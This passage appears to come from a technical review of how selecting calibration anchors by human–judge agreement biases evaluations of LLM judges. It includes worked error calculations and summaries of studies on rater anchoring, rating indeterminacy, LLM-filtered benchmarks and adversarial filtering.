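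The mistake was common among specialists. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. The distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all these papers were wrong. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results", and better-looking results give authors and journals a reason to overlook it. A company that wants to show that its judge works has the same incentive.

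Kriegeskorte and colleagues also distinguish reporting accurate results selectively from distorting the results. Selecting anchors by agreement can do both. If the human and judge means are exact, the small gap on each chosen answer is real, and the mistake is to assume that other answers have similar gaps. If the means are noisy, even the gaps on the chosen answers look smaller than they are.

### The size of the effect

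To calculate the effect, we assume a lenient judge whose gap is normally distributed across answers, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1. At first, we treat the human means as exact and ignore the judge spread. The evaluator keeps answers with a gap of at most 0.5 in either direction.

For a gap with mean m and standard deviation s, and a tolerance of t, let

a = (−t − m) / s and b = (t − m) / s

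The share of answers that pass is

Z = Φ(b) − Φ(a)

and their mean gap is

m − s × (φ(b) − φ(a)) / Z

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. Here a = −1.5 and b = −0.5, so Z = 0.309 − 0.067 = 0.242. About 24% of the answers pass, and their mean gap is 1 − (0.352 − 0.130) / 0.242 = 0.08.

The variance of the gaps that pass is

s² × [1 − (b φ(b) − a φ(a)) / Z − ((φ(b) − φ(a)) / Z)²]

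which comes to 0.077. The root-mean-square error, which combines the average gap with its variation, is therefore √(0.08² + 0.077) = 0.29. On the whole pool it is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The table shows how the result changes with the tolerance.

| Largest gap allowed | Share of answers kept | Mean gap | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.72 | 1.06 |
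| 1 | 48% | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Even a loose filter that removes only 16% of the answers makes the bias look more than a quarter smaller than it is. With a strict filter, the apparent error depends almost entirely on the tolerance. Gaps limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 are spread fairly evenly over that range, and an even spread has a root-mean-square of 0.5/√3 = 0.29 for any judge. The next table applies the 0.5 limit to three judges with different biases and the same standard deviation of 1.

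| True mean gap | True root-mean-square error | Share of answers kept | Apparent mean gap | Apparent root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 38% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 24% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 6% | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The worst judge has more than twice the error of the best, but the two look nearly identical when each is scored on just the answers where it agrees with the human raters. Only the share of answers kept clearly separates them, so an evaluator who reports agreement on a filtered set should at least report how many answers the filter removed.

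Real gaps are not exactly normally distributed, especially on a scale with five whole-number scores, so the figures are only a guide. But removing the largest gaps always lowers the root-mean-square error, whatever their distribution.

Noise in the human scores distorts the result further. Suppose each human mean has a standard error of 0.5, as it would with four raters whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. The lenient judge's mean gap on the selected answers then appears to be 0.06. If four new people rated the same answers, it would rise to about 0.25, because the filter favoured answers that the original raters happened to score too high. The new ratings correct the distortion on these answers, but the evaluator needs answers outside the selected set to see that the true mean gap over the whole pool is still 1.

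### Five forms of circularity

In the strict sense, circularity means that a judge's scores help choose the items an evaluator later uses to correct or test that judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) uses the word more broadly for any feedback loop between how developers build a system and how they evaluate it. The table includes the strict cases and two wider problems. It lists them from least to most harmful, ranked mainly by how much an evaluator has to redo to discover the mistake.

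| What the evaluator does | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the judge on the anchors | The judge's errors look too small | A test on random items |
| Fits a score map on the anchors | Most of the bias remains in later scores | A test on random items |
| Compares judges on items that one of them helped choose | A worse judge can win | A test of every judge on the same random items |
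| Shows raters the judge's score before they give their own | Human scores move toward the judge's | New ratings by people who haven't seen the judge's scores |
| Relies on human scores that share the judge's errors | Errors count as agreement | Evidence other than ratings |

Testing on the anchors produces the largest numerical distortion in the example, 0.29 instead of 1.41, but it doesn't change the judge or the human scores, so a fair test can correct the figure. Until then, the figure can mislead people. *LLJ Cards* (2026) notes that correlation with human judgments is common evidence that a judge is valid, but also that validity concerns how people interpret scores in a particular context and isn't a fixed property of a test. High agreement on items chosen for agreement therefore supports, at most, a claim about items of that kind.

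A score map fitted to the agreed anchors carries the mistake into later scores. For the lenient judge, a constant correction fitted this way subtracts 0.08 points and leaves a bias of 0.92. It reduces the root-mean-square error on new answers only from 1.41 to 1.36, whereas subtracting the full point would reduce it to 1.00. If the evaluator checks the map on a held-out half of the agreed anchors, the error appears to be 0.28.

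Adding more agreed anchors makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it, and even ten thousand would still give an average gap of about 0.08. Ten random answers would give an estimate centred on the correct value of 1, with a standard error of 0.32. A more flexible map doesn't help either. Every agreed anchor has a judge score within half a point of its human score, so any map that fits these anchors well will leave scores almost unchanged over the range they cover.

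### Comparing judges on one judge's items

Suppose the evaluator compares the lenient judge with an unbiased rival whose gaps also have a standard deviation of 1. The rival is better, with a root-mean-square error of 1.00 against 1.41. If the two judges' errors are independent, selecting answers on which the lenient judge agrees with people doesn't change the rival's errors. On those answers the rival still has an error of 1.00, while the lenient judge appears to have an error of 0.29, so the worse judge seems more than three times as accurate.

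This is more harmful than a poor score map because the evaluator may discard the rival and never test it again. Keeping only the answers on which both judges agree with people doesn't make the comparison fair either. About 9% of the answers would remain, and the two judges would look tied, with errors of 0.29 and 0.28.

Dietz and colleagues show a related problem with search systems. They used the 60 best entries in a 2024 track of TREC, a series of evaluations in which systems retrieve documents for a set of questions. An LLM judge called Umbrela scores how relevant each document is. On the original entries, Umbrela and human assessors disagreed about which of two entries was better in about 8% of pairs, a Kendall correlation of 0.84. Dietz and colleagues then reordered the documents in each entry by Umbrela's scores and used Umbrela to score the reordered lists.

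The two evaluations now disagreed on 18% of pairs, and the correlation fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, where a new method has to show an improvement, it was only 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's ratings but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones. Reordering had still improved the lists according to the human assessors, so the judge was useful as part of a search system. It became a poor measure because the systems under test already contained its scores. This experiment involved selecting documents within each system's results, not anchors, so it doesn't measure the size of the bias from anchor selection in practice.

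### Human scores given after seeing the judge's

Many evaluation tools show a person the judge's score and ask them to confirm or change it. People are then likely to accept the LLM's labels without enough scrutiny, which Dietz and colleagues call the rubber-stamp effect. This is more harmful than selecting the wrong items because it changes the human scores an evaluator would use to find the other mistakes. A random test set offers no protection if the raters saw the judge's scores before rating it.

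*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, choosing among 20 themes. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. The paper scored GPT-4's labels against the human ones using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises wrong labels and missed ones.

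GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who worked without suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of other people who saw GPT-4's labels as they worked. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the entire improvement came from the change in the human labels. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 quotes without suggestions and in 19 with them. People who saw the labels also took longer, although they may have spent part of the extra time on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

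Ratings influenced by a model's suggestions would pass a filter for low disagreement among human raters as well as one for a small gap between humans and the judge. Without suggestions, only 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five people. That share rose to 38% when the interface highlighted the labels in advance. An evaluator who saw only the second set of ratings could mistake them for five independent opinions in close agreement.

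Experts show the effect too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a model's labels 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Neither experiment shows which set of human labels is more accurate. The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had missed, but even then the higher figure is not an independent measure of the model.

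In an experiment with clearer right answers, seeing a suggestion first made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people to judge fictional criminal cases with testimony that pointed to guilt or innocence. Half gave their own judgment first, and half first saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. When the assessment was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. When it was right, 63.2% of those who saw it first were accurate in both cases of this kind, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

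Seeing the judge's score improves the human score when the judge is right and worsens it when the judge is wrong, so the judge's errors, which matter most to an evaluator, tend to disappear from the data. Asking people to judge first is not enough if they can revise their answer later. Only 43.2% of the people who had judged first gave an accurate verdict after they saw the wrong assessment and could respond to it. The evaluator should therefore keep the first score.

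Dietz overstates the result of this experiment in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* by citing it as evidence that people usually agree blindly with the machine. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment. Among the 76 who saw it before judging, 15 accepted it, 26 chose the correct verdict, and 35 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. The assessment mostly moved people partway toward it. Even a partial shift is a serious problem for anchors, because moving a human score halfway to the judge's score halves the gap between them.

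Dietz also says the error can spread, because developers often put the corrected scores back into the judge's prompt as examples. Any influence the judge had on those scores is then fed back to it as human evidence. Collecting scores from people who haven't seen the judge's avoids this, but Dietz warns that people find it hard to reduce a long answer to a single number under a complex rubric, and that they often refine their criteria as they go. She prefers to have experts specify what information a good answer should contain and have the LLM look for it. This gives people a task they do well, although an evaluator still has to check whether the LLM finds the information correctly.

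### Errors that people and the judge share

Agreement can't reveal an error that human raters and the judge share. If the raters score a long answer 1.5 points too high and the judge scores it 1.7 points too high, their scores differ by only 0.2 points.

Selecting anchors by agreement makes errors that the judge shares with human raters look safer than they are. When the judge's score for an answer is close to the human score, any large error by the judge must be one that the human raters made too, in the same direction and by nearly the same amount. A strict filter keeps these shared errors and removes the judge's other large errors.

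Human and judge scores can also match because both had to choose one score when several were reasonable, a condition that *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls rating indeterminacy. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. A rater who considers both readings reasonable still has to answer yes or no, and the data don't record that the other answer was nearly as good.

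Suppose ten people must each label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and seven choose "not toxic". If two of those seven would also have accepted "toxic", then five of the ten consider "toxic" a reasonable label. A moderator who removes any comment for which at least half of the raters consider "toxic" reasonable should remove this one. But a judge that answers "not toxic" gets credit for agreement because it matches the label most raters chose.

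Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing among nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. Each model rated every item twice, once by giving a single answer and once by giving every answer it considered reasonable. When the judges were later used to filter content and estimate how common a property is, those chosen by their agreement with single human ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using sets of reasonable answers.

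On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the single human ratings, and Mistral Small came second to last. When Guerdan and colleagues instead measured whether the judges would remove the same comments as people, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about 30% worse.

This reversal depends on an assumption about the human raters. The datasets contained only single human ratings, so the researchers had to model which other answers people would have accepted. They varied the chance that a person who said "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". At zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge for the filtering task as well, but Mistral Small overtook it when the chance reached 30%. The same chance for the models ranged from 4% to 44%, so 30% is plausible, but nobody had measured it for these raters. The experiment shows that agreement with single ratings can select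 a worse judge, but not how often.

The problem can occur even when no items are selected, so testing on a random sample won't solve it. Guerdan and colleagues recommend either adding an answer such as "maybe", with clear instructions on when to use it, or asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. For data that already has single ratings, collecting both single and multiple-answer ratings on about 100 items worked almost as well in their experiments as having both for every item. The same information would help in choosing anchors, since an item on which people accept both a 2 and a 4 is a poor example of either score.

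### Objections

Anchors chosen for agreement don't always make a test circular. The test is fair if the anchors appear only as examples in the judge's prompt and the evaluator then tests the judge on fresh random answers with independent human scores. The judge may learn little from examples it already scored correctly, but the test result will reflect that. Kriegeskorte and colleagues likewise accept selective analysis when the final test uses independent data.

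The test answers have to be a random sample of the whole pool. The answers left over after picking the anchors make the judge look worse than it is. In the example of the lenient judge, removing the 24% of answers with a gap of at most 0.5 raises the mean gap from 1.00 to 1.29 and the root-mean-square error from 1.41 to 1.62. The bias is small if the evaluator takes only a few anchors from a large pool.

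Selecting items by human spread alone keeps the judge from influencing the selection, but it can still make the judge look more accurate than it is over the whole pool. Suppose people agree closely on 60% of the answers, and the judge's root-mean-square error is 0.6 on those and 1.5 on the rest. An evaluator who tests the judge only on the first group will report 0.6, although its error over the whole pool is 1.06. The 0.6 is accurate but selectively reported, and the evaluator can fix this by stating that it applies only to answers on which people agree. Part of the 1.5 may come from noise in the human means, so the true difference between the groups could be smaller.

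Another proposal is to have a different judge select the anchors. For this reason, *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* excluded the judge under evaluation from its search for representative conversations. Excluding a judge helps less if the remaining judges make similar errors. Suppose a second judge is just as lenient as the first, and their gaps have correlation r. If the evaluator keeps answers on which the second judge is within 0.5 of the human mean, the first judge's apparent mean gap is 1 − 0.92r, which is 1.00 when the gaps are uncorrelated, 0.54 at r = 0.5, and 0.26 at r = 0.8.

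There is some reason to expect LLM judges to share errors. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Llama scored 0.62 against each other's labels, but only 0.47 and 0.44 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. Noise in the human labels could explain part of that difference. Dietz and colleagues warn that models from different families may share biases because their training data overlap.

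Two judges' observed gaps can also be correlated because both are measured from the same human mean. If that mean is too high by chance, both lenient judges look more accurate. With independent judge errors and the standard error of 0.5 used above, the correlation between the observed gaps is 0.2. Selecting anchors with the second judge would then lower the first judge's apparent mean gap to about 0.81.

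Perhaps the strongest defence of agreed items is that they have better human scores, since a large gap can mean that the raters were careless. This is true only to the extent that the variation in the gap comes from the raters. For the lenient judge, the judge contributes a variance of 1 and the human means contribute 0.5² = 0.25. So when an answer's gap is one point above the usual gap, on average 0.8 points of the excess come from the judge and 0.2 from the raters. Dropping that answer mostly removes evidence about the judge. If the two variances were reversed, the defence would be largely right.

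A filter on the gap between human and judge scores removes human errors and judge errors together, because it uses only the difference between the two scores. Random mistakes by raters average out over many answers, so they don't justify discarding answers with the usual one-point gap. An evaluator who doubts some of the human scores can keep the answers that the judge got wrong by collecting more ratings for the doubtful answers, or by subtracting the expected human noise from the squared gaps.

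## Experiments on items selected by agreement

No published experiment appears to select one set of anchors by human–judge agreement and another at random, correct the same judge with each set, and compare the errors on new items. The closest is the anchor search in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, but it didn't require the human and judge scores for a conversation to be close.

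Evaluators have used LLMs to select test items. *DKL* (2026) tests language models on questions about two books. Llama 3.1 70B first rated every question and its reference answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those with a 10, which cut the larger set from 2,269 questions to 1,554. The filter helped, removing about 71% of the questions that people had found to be badly formed. The researchers then used the closely related Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and checked its verdicts against human labels on questions that had passed the filter. The measured agreement between judge and people therefore applies only to questions that a related model had already given the top rating.

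Experiments on other kinds of selection are informative because the bias derived in the previous section needs only two conditions. Items must be selected partly by someone's scores, and a later measurement must use the same scores or others with similar errors. The scores can come from people, an LLM or both.

### Items on which people agree

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied selection by human agreement. They reanalysed three software-engineering benchmarks, each with a judge that the original study had found to be among its best.

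| Material | Items | Raters per item | Scale | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Java and Python code | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of Java code | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

A commit message is a programmer's note on a change to the code. Raters scored how well each message described the change ("What") and how well it explained the reason for it ("Why").

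Their method, Consensus-Sensitive Judge Evaluation, groups items by how closely the human raters agree and then evaluates the judge separately on each group. For commit messages, consensus is high if all six raters gave the same score, partial if their highest and lowest scores differed by one point, and low if they differed by two or more. The table shows the share of messages in each group and GPT-4's agreement with the median human score, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

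| Consensus | What: share | What: GPT-4 | Why: share | Why: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8.5% | 0.87 | 21.2% | 0.58 |
| Partial | 46.5% | 0.51 | 28.8% | 0.76 |
| Low | 45.0% | 0.15 | 50.0% | 0.63 |
| All messages | 100% | 0.41 | 100% | 0.75 |

Requiring unanimous scores would leave an evaluator with 34 of the 400 messages on the What criterion, fewer than seven per score level even if they were spread evenly over the five levels. Unanimity was more common for the code summaries (30% to 64%, depending on the criterion and language), but only three people rated each one. The readability benchmark had nine raters, and unanimity was so rare that He and colleagues instead accepted items on which more than half the raters gave the median score.

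Selecting unanimous messages would also raise GPT-4's apparent agreement with people on What from 0.41 to 0.87, but lower it on Why from 0.75 to 0.58. The drop is probably because the unanimous Why scores are concentrated at a few levels, which raises chance agreement, so a few errors reduce alpha sharply. He and colleagues give this explanation for the more extreme results of newer judges. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had an alpha of 0.60 on all Why messages and −0.03 on the unanimous ones. A low alpha on a set of agreed anchors may therefore reflect a narrow range of scores more than a bad judge.

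#### A fair human baseline

Studies often compare how well a judge agrees with the median human score to how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge because a median is less noisy than one person's score. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, such a comparison puts the judges ahead of people on task quality. When a judge and a third person were both compared with the mean score of the same two people, the judges' correlation was about 0.49 and the third person's was about 0.55.

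He and colleagues make a similar correction by holding out each rater in turn and comparing that person's scores with the median of the others.

| Criterion | Judge and median | Two people | Held-out person and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, What | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, Why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

On Why and readability, the judge seems better than people in the usual comparison but worse in the matched one. The matched comparison is weak evidence that people are better on these two criteria, since the gap is only 0.03 on Why and isn't statistically significant on readability, but it shows no advantage for the judge.

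#### How selection changes the comparison

A matched baseline doesn't remove the effect of selection. Suppose three raters with independent errors each give an item its true score 60% of the time, one point too low 20% of the time, and one point too high 20% of the time. We group the items by whether the first two raters agree.

| Items | Share | First two raters match each other | Third rater matches one of the first two, picked at random |
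|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| First two agree | 44% | 100% | 53% |
| First two differ | 56% | 0% | 37% |

The third rater is exactly as good as the other two but seems far better than them on the disputed items and far worse on the agreed ones, because only the first two raters' errors affected which items went into each group.

The same arithmetic applies to anchors if the first rater is a person and the second is an LLM judge. The row of agreed items then describes anchors chosen because the human and the judge gave exactly the same score. The judge matches the human score on all of them, but a new and equally good human rater would match that score on only 53%.

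He and colleagues used two controls to measure this effect in real ratings. The first splits the six commit-message raters into two groups of three. One group's scores determine which messages count as disputed, and the other group's scores provide the human baseline and the median against which the judge is tested. They averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose the first group.

On disputed Why messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median, against 0.40 among the human raters. A held-out person reached 0.57, which cut GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to a non-significant 0.06. With separate groups for selection and scoring, the lead was 0.03. Most of the original lead therefore came from comparing GPT-4 with a median but the human raters with each other. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when compared with individual raters instead of a median, so some of its advantage may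 be real.

The second control puts a person in the judge's role, which also works with only three raters. One criterion for code summaries was whether they covered the important content. On the summaries that the raters disputed most, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than the matched human baseline in both Java and Python. He and colleagues then held out one person as the "judge" and used disagreement between the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. This person led the other two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. An ordinary rater can therefore score well above the human baseline on items chosen because other people disagree about them.

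Human agreement on unanimous commit messages is 1.00 by construction, but it fell to 0.93 for What and 0.76 for Why when the held-out rater had no say in which messages counted as unanimous. Identical scores from five raters therefore don't guarantee that a sixth would agree, and an evaluator can't report the perfect agreement on such anchors as evidence of their quality. Part of the fall on Why may again come from alpha's sensitivity to a narrow range of scores.

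The experiment measures the effect of selecting items by human scores. The LLM judges' scores played no part in the selection, so the results don't show how much better a judge would look if items were selected by the gap between its scores and the human ones. He and colleagues also didn't use any of the items to correct a judge.

#### Weighting items instead of removing them

For comparisons that need one number, He and colleagues propose a measure called Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It gives disputed items less weight instead of dropping them. For each item, let C be the average distance between two human scores, D the average distance between the judge's score and a human score, and R the distance expected if a scorer guessed from the overall score frequencies. The weight of an item is w = max(0, R − C), and

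HCA = Σ w (R − D) / Σ w (R − C)

A judge gets about 0 if it guesses, and 1 if it agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other. If all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has 0. Low-consensus messages make up 50% of the Why benchmark but 17% of its total weight. GPT-4 scored 0.75 on What and 0.87 on Why.

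These weights could also be used to fit a score map, because they use no judge scores and keep items the judge gets wrong. But the same human ratings determine both the weights and the human reference. Items on which the raters agreed by chance receive too much weight, so a new human rater as good as the panel would probably score slightly below 1.

### Items that an LLM approves

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studied something closer to a filter on the human–judge gap. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A language model passes if it gives the sentence intended to be grammatical a higher probability than the other. Benchmark developers usually ask native speakers whether they prefer the intended sentence, and Tang and Qu tested whether LLMs can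 do this check.

The experiments used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 human raters, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. In 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones, at most half the raters chose the intended sentence. A validator should find these pairs, although some may reflect dialect differences rather than benchmark mistakes. The validators were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. They either chose the more natural sentence of each pair or rated each sentence separately. The table gives the results for English, with each validator tested against human raters who were not part of it.

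| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Unsupported pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| LLMs choosing a sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| LLMs rating each sentence | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% |

The LLMs that chose a sentence agreed with the majority at least as often as five people did, yet they found less than half as many unsupported pairs as one person. Both can be true because nearly all the labels are right. A program that always chose the intended sentence would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of pairs and find none of the unsupported ones. The gap was much smaller on the French pairs, where LLMs that chose a sentence found 38–46% of the unsupported pairs and one person found 50%.

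Rating the sentences separately exposed more unsupported pairs but also rejected many sound ones. Tang and Qu examined what this does to a benchmark by testing ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Before scoring any of these models, they settled on the main filter, which rejects a pair unless Gemini rates the intended sentence higher. Among pairs that people supported, the models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those the filter rejected than on those it accepted. Accuracy was also lower on rejected pairs for all 70 combinations of a validator and a tested model.

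Deleting the rejected pairs raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random did not change it. On the French benchmark, the filter removed 426 pairs, including 341 that people supported, and kept 27 of the 112 that people did not support. The models scored 3.4 points higher on this version than on one filtered by people. On the English benchmark, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the models' average accuracy was the same on both versions.

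Tang and Qu tested whether the rejected pairs are simply hard for everyone by having people do the rejecting. Pairs that one person rejected were 13.7 points harder for the models, and pairs that a majority of three rejected were 21.7 points harder, compared with 19.5 for the main LLM filter. General difficulty therefore probably explains much of the effect. But pairs that the LLMs rejected when choosing a sentence were 27.5 to 30.4 points harder, even though the LLMs rejected about as many pairs as three people did. This suggests that the LLMs' preferences resemble the tested models' errors more closely than human doubts do.

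A replication on 756 Dutch pairs, with the method fixed in advance, gave weaker results in the same direction. Supported pairs that the filter rejected were 13.4 points harder, and deleting all the rejected pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion did. But human and LLM filtering produced almost the same average accuracy, and only one of the seven validators clearly rejected harder pairs than a single person did.

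In this experiment, the filter kept items on which an LLM agreed with a trusted label and deleted the others, much as a strict limit on the human–judge gap would. The deleted items included many like item B in the worked example of penalty weights, on which people agree and the model is wrong. The tested models still benefited from this selection, even though the validators were different LLMs.

Tang and Qu tested small models and didn't fit a correction to the selected items. Their results don't show how large the effect would be for a judge that grades on a five-point scale. They suggest that validators and tested models share preferences because both learned from similar text, but their data can't confirm this.

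### Items on which models agree with themselves or each other

An evaluator may instead keep items on which the judge is consistent. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AFaCTA* with GPT-4, now an old model. GPT-4 had to decide whether a sentence from a political speech contained a checkable factual claim. It answered in three ways: directly, after separating facts from opinions, and after comparing arguments for both answers. It used the third method twice, with the arguments in reverse order the second time. GPT-4 counted as fully consistent if all four answers matched.

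Without seeing GPT-4's answers, two experts labelled 816 sentences from US governors' 2022 speeches. They then discussed their disagreements to settle on the correct labels. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy with the experts' average accuracy before the discussion.

| Sentences | Share | GPT-4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 fully consistent | 48.78% | 98.49% | 94.85% |
| GPT-4 inconsistent | 51.22% | 74.64% | 90.79% |
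| All | 100% | 86.27% | 92.77% |

GPT-4 beat the experts by 3.6 percentage points on the consistent sentences but was 6.5 points behind them over the whole set. The consistent sentences were easier for the experts too, who scored 4 points higher on them than on the others, but GPT-4 scored 24 points higher.

The 98.49% figure is a fair estimate of GPT-4's accuracy on sentences of this kind because the experts worked independently of GPT-4. It would be misleading as an estimate of GPT-4's accuracy on political speeches in general. Ni and colleagues report both figures and propose automatic labelling only for the consistent half, which is a sound use of the selection.

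In their results, agreement between three different ways of asking was also a much better guide to accuracy than repetition of one. When GPT-4 answered the direct question 11 times, all 11 answers matched on 58.09% of the sentences, but its accuracy on those was only 84.18%. A small judge spread comes from repeating one prompt, so it gives less reason to trust an anchor than agreement across differently designed prompts would. Even with agreement across the three ways of asking, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than the experts. It was right on 90.40% of the sentences on which it was fully consistent, compared with 93.79% for the experts.

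Human labels did not influence which sentences counted as consistent, so the study measures selection by a judge alone. Adding a limit on the gap between human and judge would also remove the consistent sentences that GPT-4 got wrong, so its accuracy on the rest would be 100% by construction.

Agreement between models raises a similar problem. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Llama 3.1 8B compared its summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. A majority vote of three other models (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) served as the reference. The researchers counted a case as bias if Llama preferred its own summary and the majority preferred GPT-3.5's. They then checked 283 of the reference verdicts against human judgments.

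| Cases | Human agreement with the reference models |
|---|---|
| Llama and the reference models both prefer Llama's summary | 84.7% |
| Llama and the reference models both prefer GPT-3.5's summary | 90.5% |
| Llama prefers its own, the reference models prefer GPT-3.5's | 43.8% |
| All | 80.2% |

People agreed with the reference models 80.2% of the time overall, but less than half the time on the cases that define the bias, about as often as guessing would produce. The percentages imply that there were only about 30 to 60 such cases, so the true rate could easily be a little above or below 50%. Either way, the reference models can't substitute for people in establishing which of these cases show real bias.

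*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. An LLM that is unsure which of two answers is better may choose its own without favouring it. The paper reproduced four well-known studies of self-preference and controlled for this uncertainty, which accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average. With the control, half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

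The figures from *Breaking the Mirror* mean that a panel of LLMs may be least reliable on the items where its verdict would matter most for choosing anchors. People usually agree with the panel when it agrees with the judge, but when the two disagree, the panel's verdict is a poor guide to what people prefer. It therefore can't confirm that a disputed item has the right score. The study covers pairwise choices between short summaries and doesn't test anchors selected this way.

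### Items that a model gets wrong

Researchers have also done the opposite, keeping only items that a chosen model, the adversary, got wrong. They used this method, called adversarial filtering, to make harder benchmarks around 2021, when language models had nearly mastered many existing ones.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested adversarial filtering with 18 models as adversaries and four datasets. Their filter, an adapted version of the AFLite algorithm, trains many simple classifiers on a partly trained adversary's internal representations of the items. It removes the items that most of these classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest. The researchers trained separate copies of all 18 models and evaluated them on the filtered datasets.

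Filtering with stronger adversaries generally made the tests harder for all models. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The effect was largest for the adversary itself. No model rose in the ranking on a test filtered by its own base model, and nearly all dropped several places, except the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

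This result confirms, in real data, that a model looks worse than other models on items selected for its errors. The tested models were separate copies from those used for filtering, so the effect comes from stable weaknesses of the base model and not just from random errors in one training run. An evaluator who builds a test from the items a judge got wrong should expect a new version of that judge to do badly on it too.

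The filter also favoured items on which human annotators disagreed. MNLI and another dataset, SNLI, have five human labels per item, and average agreement among these labels fell as the adversary became stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Anchors chosen for a large human–judge gap may likewise be ambiguous or wrongly labelled rather than difficult.

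Human-written tests showed similar signs. People wrote the items in the ANLI dataset to fool a particular model. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa-Large, most models performed at chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. Phang and colleagues had only a few such datasets and drew no firm conclusion from them.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that adversarial filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the adversary model has already mastered, so another model that lacks the skill isn't penalized. Anchors chosen only from disputed items have a similar gap, because they leave out the kinds of answer that the judge scores accurately.

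These experiments used text classifiers, so they don't measure how far a judge's average score would shift on a human scale. Some of the instability in the rankings came from noise, because a few items can change the order when every model scores between 35% and 45%.

Together with the minimal-pair study, these experiments suggest that when an LLM that is not being compared selects the items, selection may distort a comparison between judges less than it distorts an estimate of how large their errors are. Tang and Qu's filter raised the scores of all ten models but changed the order of at most two of the 45 pairs, and none of those models had done the filtering. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, the model that had done the filtering lost several places.

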